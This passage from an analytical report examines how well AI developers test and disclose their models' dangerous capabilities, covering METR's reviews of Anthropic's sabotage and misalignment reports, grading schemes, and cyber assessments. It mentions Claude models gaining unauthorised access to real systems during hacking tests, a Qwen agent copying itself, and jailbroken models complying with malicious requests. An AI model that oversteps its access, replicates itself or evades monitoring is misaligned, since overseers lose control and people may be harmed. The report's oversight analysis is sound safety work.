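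The evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem is weaker than the evidence that it existed. SecureBio confirmed the improvement with the same test that had revealed the problem, and a developer can fix a model's behaviour on one kind of request without fixing it on similar ones. New requests that OpenAI had not seen would be a better check.

SecureBio accepted suggestions from OpenAI on how to bring out the model's full ability but kept control of its methods. It also compared its work with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access.

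### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done the most to develop outside reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Four more reviews followed in 2026.

| Date | Subject | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was |
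| May | Automated research, in the February risk report | Additional non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the argument was inadequate |
| 5 November | Automated research, in the August risk report | The private report and extensive other internal data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

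For the March review, Anthropic showed METR five passages that it withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR (2026) said that it and Anthropic disagreed mainly about sensitivity, meaning how likely Anthropic's assessment was to detect misalignment if it existed. In May, METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

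Three METR staff wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

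The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because a case for safety that depends mainly on the models' limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

The public report omits some of the evidence behind METR's criticism. Examples that Anthropic withheld led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring, and without METR they would not have known that. This is the strongest argument for having outsiders read the private version.

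For that review, METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic therefore allowed a critical review to be published, but it might not have allowed a harsher one.

METR had better terms of access in November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

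The public and private reports again differed in an important way. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

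No one can measure the pace of research to within 1.5%, so "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as METR suggested. Anthropic had some grounds for its wording, because it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The finding still supports the earlier doubts about Anthropic's unpublished evidence on automated research. If the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, the models Anthropic released in September may have crossed it too, since they were presumably no less capable.

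The Future of Life Institute's finding can be correct for the nine flagships and still give the impression that nobody did this kind of work. METR had published two reviews in 2026 before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but they covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, while the Institute assessed Opus 4.7. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's arguments about more recent models, but its October and November reviews came months after Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, so they could influence only later decisions.

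### How independent the reviewers are

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, including company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

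The proposal had already attracted criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

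METR said publicly in May that Anthropic had not made its case, which is evidence that these ties do not determine its conclusions. Social ties can still affect how hard a reviewer looks. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication, but it could end the arrangement, and six people cannot examine everything that a large company does. Illinois's requirement for independent audits would make outside review less dependent on a company's invitation.

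Another objection to outside review is that the public may have to trust one more private judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing while there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. AI evaluators have few agreed rules to apply, unlike accountants checking a company's figures. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop better standards.

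Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold details of computing power or monitoring gaps, but a weaker reason to withhold a more precise summary figure, such as the estimated speed-up of research, which Anthropic could have given without explaining how to achieve the speed-up.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer reaches any conclusion. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering material for METR's review discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company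 then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing for the review.

Outside organisations can also cause accidents. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. An accident in AISI's own testing affected nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

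### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers need employees to answer their questions candidly. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, linked the decision to contact with METR.

Korbak and OpenAI give different accounts of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR but gave him no further details. He added that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI was not more specific, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

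Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid. The public record doesn't show whether that happened. But employees who can't tell what Korbak did wrong may share less with outsiders, whatever OpenAI intended. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what staff may disclose, and by giving staff a way to check when they are unsure.

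### Models whose developers publish little

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish little or nothing about their models' dangerous capabilities, and much of the evidence on models from Z.ai and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, also comes from outsiders. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which included questions about outside testing before release. Outsiders can still test many Chinese models without the developer's cooperation, because they can download the weights.

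In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with American models. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

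CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny, but anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests. For open-weight models, the gap in ability is more informative than how well a model resists malicious requests, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. The results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about DeepSeek V4.

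In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that an agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B made a running copy of itself in nine of ten trials. This was much easier than the full replication process, which AISI tests in parts, because the agent did not have to steal its own files or pay for a computer. The result showed that a model anyone could download was able to complete one step of that process.

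Recent evidence on open-weight models consists mostly of comparisons. AISI's July 2026 estimate put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, and Induction Labs has tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on AI research tasks. If an open-weight model matches a closed model from six months earlier, the closed model's published tests roughly indicate what the open one can do. OpenAI has treated its flagship models as High in biology since GPT-5 in August 2025, so it would be unwise to assume that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 fell below that level. This inference is weak for any single subject, because a model can catch up in coding and remain behind in virology.

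### What testing after release can replace

Testing after release lets researchers take months, use the product that customers have, and run the same test on several developers' models. They can also notice unannounced changes, as SecureBio did when one Anthropic model began answering many more benign biology questions. With open weights, they have white-box access and can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

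Closed models are harder for outsiders to evaluate. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a public product can hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests may prevent testers from collecting enough data. The developer may also replace the model before anyone can repeat the evaluation.

Testing after release also can't inform the decision to release. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can still add filters, restrict access or withdraw it, although some harm may already have occurred. With an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people and change its next model.

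## How reviewers have graded the published evaluations

Several groups have graded what developers publish about their evaluations, but they don't all define quality the same way. Some may look for breadth, meaning tests for many dangers, and others for validity, meaning that a model that does well on a test really has the dangerous ability. Reviewers may also ask whether the testers brought out the model's full ability and compared its score with a meaningful baseline, and whether the developer published enough detail for others to check the work and drew a conclusion that follows from the results. A company can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, for example by publishing full details of a test that is too easy.

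### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest set of grades. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, one of which is risk assessment. The panel included computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and governance specialists such as Robert Trager. The experts worked from summaries that the Institute had prepared, and not every expert graded every area. In risk assessment they considered six indicators:

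- whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities
- how clearly it explains its elicitation
- whether it runs uplift trials
- whether it commissions independent reviews of its evaluations
- whether outsiders test the model before release
- whether it pays people who report flaws in the model or its safeguards

Half of these concern checks by outsiders, so a company with excellent tests of its own can still get a mediocre grade.

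Each expert gave a company one letter for the whole area, and the Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. On its scale an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. Suppose that a company deserves an A on four indicators and an F on the other two. An expert who weights all six equally would give it

4 × 4.0 / 6 ≈ 2.67,

which is a C+. An expert who gives half the weight to the two failures would arrive at 2.0, a C. The real cases resembled this example, because the Institute found neither an uplift trial nor a commissioned independent review for any of the nine flagship models. With equal weights, even a company with straight As on the other four indicators could not have got more than a C+.

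The Institute averages the experts' grades and seems to round down to the nearest letter. The table compares the July grades for risk assessment with those from the previous edition, published in December 2025. The last column shows the range of scores each July letter implies.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Implied July score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ | 2.3 to 2.7 |
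| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| xAI | D (1.18) | D- | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | F | Below 0.7 |
| Alibaba | D (1.00) | F | Below 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F | Below 0.7 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Below 0.7 |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. Google DeepMind's December score was 0.02 short of a B-. OpenAI's grade across all six areas fell from a C+ to a C between the two editions because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28.

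Outside testing helps explain some of the changes. In December, the Institute's experts praised Z.ai for its outside testing and for letting testers publish without censorship, but in its 2026 survey response Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Outside testing also helps explain why the Institute ranks OpenAI first in this area, although the top three companies received the same letter grade. Five organisations tested GPT-5.5 or its early versions, while the Institute lists only AISI as an outside tester of Claude Opus 4.7.

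The lower scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba are harder to explain. Both lost more than 0.3 points, though neither had published anything about dangerous capability tests before either edition. The experts probably graded more strictly the second time. Two people had left the panel and one had joined, which can shift the average in a group this small. If five experts grade an area, and a new member gives a C where a former member gave an A, the average falls by 0.4. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

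The lower grades for Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore weak evidence that their testing got worse. Meta's higher grade is stronger evidence of improvement, since it came despite apparently stricter grading and after the company replaced a sparse document with a detailed one.

The grades also reflect the experts' views about which harms matter. One expert in July criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", and one in December objected that no company assessed risks to the environment. The evidence behind the grade, which the Institute publishes in full, is more useful than the grade itself to someone who only wants to know whether a company tests properly for biological weapons risks.

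### STREAM, a checklist for reporting

A checklist leaves less to the grader's taste. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one for reporting the results of chemical and biological question sets, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria form six groups:

- **Relevance.** The developer explains which threat the test concerns and which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and gives a sample question.
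- **Construction and grading.** It states the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how it checked the grading.
- **Elicitation.** It names the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the methods it used to get the best performance.
- **Performance.** It gives average or maximum scores, the number of runs and the margin of error.
- **Baseline.** It describes the people whose scores it uses for comparison, or explains why it has no human baseline.
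- **Interpretation.** It states its overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

The last group is unusual because it covers the decision as well as the test. Readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion from a developer that had two months to interpret its results than the same conclusion from one that had two days.

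Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who helped create the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Two of them independently scored most of the tests, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication.

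At least one report partly or fully satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria the reviewers counted, and no report satisfied the other seven. No single test came close to 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a set of questions on faulty laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each company left out information that another published. For example, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology scores but no expert baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert baseline but no margins of error.

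Omitting expert scores or a harder version of a test can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed steady progress and nothing obviously alarming. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI's o3 report used the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder multiple-answer version, an improvement that the easier version did not show.

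None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. A company may withhold a question because it is hazardous, but the danger in stating which scores would have worried it is harder to see. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti accept that a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of setting a rigid threshold, but suggest that it could still publish an example of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

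These results describe early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of the 2026 reports. Newer system cards do better on some points. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the size of each expert panel.

Poor reporting is common in AI testing generally. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. It is therefore normal for only the developer to have measured a score, and a second tester might well get a different one.

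### Stein-Perlman's critique

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected in June 2025 that a report can include every detail and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, he looked at reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including those that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti later graded.

Stein-Perlman argues that if a model does as well as an expert on a test, the result seems to be evidence of danger. He thinks a developer that still considers the model safe should explain why, for example by showing that novices fail for reasons the test doesn't measure, and should say what result would have changed its mind. He found that the companies usually did neither, especially for biology and cyber. He concluded that the reports gave readers little reason to believe the companies' claims, though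 the claims could still be true.

One of his examples is Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that the model remained below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a less capable model could be too. In cyber, OpenAI said that its models did not solve professional-level hacking puzzles often enough. One of them had solved 70%, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been enough.

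Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made the scores too low. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman acknowledged picking his examples of bad elicitation selectively, because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis.

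#### The o3 report

The criticism fits OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 well. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats, but had not reached that level. It described one of its four question sets as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put the model just below the threshold and not above it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti independently confirmed part of the criticism when they found that none of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been different.

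OpenAI may still have been right about o3. The large laboratory trial that summer found that models of roughly the same generation gave novices no significant benefit, though it was too small to be conclusive. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* gives another reason for caution about the scores. Models now clearly exceed the expert baseline on most public multiple-choice biology tests, although they were mostly below it in early 2023.

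One commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay defended high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that ordinary tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. The same commenter did not understand why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. The defence of high thresholds is reasonable, but a company should make it in its own report, where readers can compare it with the scores.

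#### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra addresses much of the original complaint. OpenAI accepted the worrying interpretation of the model's scores on biology questions and treated the model as High. To argue that the model was not Critical, OpenAI published the thresholds that the model did not reach and explained how it had set them, which gives readers who disagree with the thresholds something specific to dispute.

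The card is less convincing on AI self-improvement. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra's 78% on research debugging too low to indicate High capability, but a score like that looks more like evidence for the capability than against it. OpenAI needed a strong argument for its threshold, particularly since it rated the next version High two months later.

The three companies did not officially reply in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's essay, but they soon changed their position. Stein-Perlman's follow-up that August, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology, but argued that their safeguards kept those models safe. Meta has since taken the same approach. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that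 the model was high-risk in biology, chemistry or cyber without safeguards, and released it because it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta had rated the previous version only moderate in cyber.

A company that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to explain why high scores don't indicate danger, which removes the old gap between results and conclusions. The published evidence on safeguards then matters more, and a reviewer who grades only capability tests will miss it.

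### Ratings of safety frameworks

Some of the most widely quoted scores measure what companies promise in their safety frameworks, not how they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French risk management nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Many of the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

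Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal with existing practices. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place.

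Stelling and colleagues deliberately ignored system cards and test results, so a company can get credit for a promise it doesn't keep. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company can also get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to catch anything. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nonetheless said that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, which nobody can establish by reading a policy. SaferAI's own scale makes this mistake easy to make, since it also describes the top scores in terms of implementation.

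Companies' rankings can reverse depending on which material reviewers assess. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which covered a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Grades also depend on the standard used. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework in July 2026, which sounds much better than SaferAI's 34%. But SaferAI was comparing companies with industries that have managed serious hazards for decades, and it graded an older version of Anthropic's policy. The two ratings also aren't fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though its own panel did the scoring.

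Ratings of promises are still useful, because outsiders can hold a company to a specific promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But the risk of being held to a promise also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". SaferAI deducts points for such language, so its ratings put some pressure on companies to make firm commitments.

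### Three cyber assessments compared

The differences in quality are easier to see in a single domain. The table compares the cyber assessments of three models, as the Future of Life Institute summarised them in July 2026.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Hacking puzzles, known flaws, 15 simulated network scenarios, open-ended search for flaws in well-protected software | 35 hacking puzzles, 1,507 known flaws, attacks on a recent version of Firefox | Multiple-choice questions, hacking puzzles |
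| Compared with | Other models and outside baselines | Earlier Claude models and Claude Mythos Preview | Other models |
| Outside testers | Irregular, AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AISI | None specified |
| Conclusion | High, not Critical | Roughly similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to other frontier models, well below human experts |
| Formal threshold | Yes | No | No rating given |

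OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5 is the strongest because one of its tests closely matches the ability its conclusion is about. The Critical level concerns attacks on well-protected targets, and GPT-5.5 failed to produce a complete attack when OpenAI tested it on well-protected software. The puzzles added little evidence because the model had saturated them, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The model may not have had enough time and help, but that is a much narrower objection than saying the test was irrelevant.

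Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 were also substantial. In the Firefox test, the company ran the model five times on each of 50 crash categories and gave partial credit for incomplete attacks. AISI tested the model on a simulated corporate network, using a task that would take a person more than ten hours, and estimated that the model completed about five hours' worth of that work.

Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.7 is roughly similar to Opus 4.6 is less satisfying. The two models scored about the same on known flaws, but Opus 4.7 gained partial control of Firefox more than twice as often. Even if the overall comparison is fair, it doesn't tell readers how dangerous either model is. Anthropic also ran its tests at the default effort setting with extended thinking off, so the scores may understate what the model can do.

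For Grok 4.1, xAI relied on two public tests, one of which is multiple-choice and so measures knowledge more than the ability to carry out an attack. xAI claimed that the model was well below human experts, but the Institute's summary contains only comparisons with other models and no human baseline. The assessment dates from November 2025, earlier than the other two, which may excuse the easier tests but does not excuse the missing rating.

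The Institute's own summary shows how a small gap in reporting can matter. It gives Opus 4.7 a score of 96% on the puzzles at pass@1, but elsewhere describes the measure for the same test as pass@10. If 96% were the pass@10 score, the success rate of single attempts could be as low as

1 − (1 − 0.96)^(1/10) ≈ 28%.

Another part of the summary reports single-attempt scores from ten trials per puzzle, so 96% is probably the average over those trials. A reader who saw only one of the three descriptions could form a very different idea of how reliable the model is.

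### Disclosure and rigour

All of these reviewers depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does poor work or does good work but says little about it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. An F for DeepSeek means that outsiders have no evidence of adequate testing, though DeepSeek may still have run tests.

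A weak test can also satisfy most of the STREAM criteria. Suppose a company gives its model an old multiple-choice exam on which every recent model beats the experts. The company could still meet most of the criteria by fully describing the questions, grading, baseline and margin of error. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, since they designed the standard to rate reporting and not the tests. Better reporting also can't make up for a lack of good tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, describes a significant shortage of widely adopted, high-quality assessments, despite recent improvements.

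Still, disclosure helps others judge rigour, because a published baseline and margin of error make it easy to notice that a test is saturated or a result inconclusive. The ambiguities in GPT-6 Astra's biology scores are visible only because OpenAI published both ways of counting refusals. A grader who penalised OpenAI for those ambiguities, but gave a less open competitor the benefit of the doubt, would be rewarding the competitor for disclosing less.

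Unpublished work is not necessarily better than it looks from outside. When METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report, the withheld examples made the company's monitoring look weaker. McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Reviewers can therefore reasonably give no credit for tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

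Some secrecy is legitimate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that withholding details may keep hazardous information out of the wrong hands, but makes evaluations harder to verify and compare. As a compromise, STREAM lets a company show the sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti gave credit for such statements when they graded the 2025 reports. This works only if the outside body has enough access to judge the tests themselves, because a statement that only confirms the missing details exist would not tell readers how good the tests are.

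## Why quality differs between developers

Developers' evaluations could differ in quality because of the law, money, the strength of their models, commercial pressure, an immature science, or the need to keep hazardous information secret. Each explains some of the variation, but the evidence comes from about ten companies, too few to isolate causes. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 comparison, only five companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Only those five described tests in biology, and all five are American or belong to an American company, so the effect of having a framework can't be separated from the effect of location or other factors. Comparisons between companies that behave differently in similar circumstances, or between one company's reports at different times, are more informative.

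### Legal duties

If developers test mainly because the law requires it, the rules in the table should predict who tests well. The requirements listed there come from the Future of Life Institute's summary. "Systemic risk" is the European term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 | State-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk, including open-ended testing, with valid and reproducible results | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
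| California, SB 53 | Published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the developer's framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same summaries | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same summaries, plus independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| China | No binding national rule on assessing frontier risks | Draft standards and non-binding guidance, as of mid-2026 |

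The European code regulates testing methods most closely. Its examples of suitable methods range from question sets to simulations, and developers choose which to use. Its "state of the art" standard also shifts over time, because it depends on what other developers do. The American laws mainly require disclosure. Developers must summarize the assessments they made under their own safety frameworks, so a company whose framework requires little testing can comply while reporting little.

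The law seems to have had some effect. The Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. But xAI faces the same American laws as Anthropic and OpenAI, and its reports are much weaker. The comparison is slightly unfair because xAI published its Grok 4.1 card in November 2025, before California's law took effect. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing detailed tests by then, so that law can't explain why they did more.

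Jurisdiction alone does not explain quality. Mistral, a clearer exception, is based in the European Union but received the lowest overall grade of the nine companies. It had also signed the code in 2025, whereas Meta refused to sign and then improved more than any other company.

Mistral's grade is weaker evidence about what enforcement can achieve, because the Institute stopped collecting information two months before enforcement was due to begin. The Institute also made sure to include at least one company from each of three continents, so Mistral may be on the list partly because of where it is based.

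The legal explanation fits China best. Its binding AI rules cover areas such as content labelling and algorithm registration, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A government framework recommends regular safety tests, including tests for loss of control, but carries no penalties. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to work on the binding rules first. The Institute's reviewers criticised this defence, describing leaving the matter entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

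### Money and priorities

Good evaluations need money and skilled staff, so a company short of either might do less. But the cost is small for a large developer. The question set LAB-Bench and the largest laboratory trial together cost $4.8 million, which is less than 0.05% of $10 billion.

xAI has raised billions of dollars but published no tests of automated AI research for Grok 4.1. It would not even have had to design any, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both used METR's RE-Bench. Reflection AI, a newcomer, managed to run a small trial with human participants for its first open-weight model.

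A shortage of specialists explains differences in testing quality better than a shortage of money does, but it can partly reflect a company's own hiring choices. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which suggests that testing was a low priority there.

A change of priorities is also the most natural explanation for Meta's improved reporting. The company was already rich when it published its sparse documentation for Llama 4, so money can't explain why its report on Muse Spark was so much better. The Institute's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a reshuffle of its leadership. But new laws were approaching at the same time, and Muse Spark performed well enough in biology and chemistry that Meta could not rule out serious harm. Either of these could have produced much of the improvement.

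### Distance from the frontier

A developer whose model is clearly weaker than those already available may reasonably test less. Anthropic does this with its own models. It ran only automated biology tests on Claude Opus 4.8 and held no expert sessions on chemical weapons, because the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview.

Developers should still test a model that is weaker overall. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on most of the same tests, but it was better than every earlier model in the comparison at predicting how unpublished biological sequences behave. Without testing, a developer could miss a similar exception in a more dangerous area.

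It is harder to justify less testing by pointing to another company's stronger model, because the two may have different safeguards. Suppose that a strong closed model could usefully answer 60% of dangerous requests, but its filters stop 99% of those answers. Someone would get useful help with

0.60 × 0.01 = 0.6%

of the requests. A weaker model without effective filters that could answer 30% would help 50 times as often. The developer of the weaker model would be wrong to conclude that it adds no risk.

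Open weights make the argument weaker still, because others can retrain the model and the developer can't withdraw it.

Distance from the frontier explains some of the difference between companies, but less than it first appears to. DeepSeek did not have a top-ten model when the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to compare. Yet DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 turned out to be only a few months behind the best closed models, and the leading companies had already published detailed assessments of the models these two matched. Being a few months behind can therefore justify publishing a shorter report, but it can't justify publishing no report. xAI can't use this justification for hacking, because it reported that Grok 4.1 performed much like other frontier models in that area.

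### Pressure to release

Developers design, run and report most of their own tests, and a worrying result can delay a product or make it more expensive to release. This gives them a reason to choose easy tests, stop testing too soon, or interpret unclear results favourably. This can happen without dishonesty, because the evidence leaves so much room for judgement.

Competition has clearly affected what companies promise to do about their results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research in two situations:

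- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

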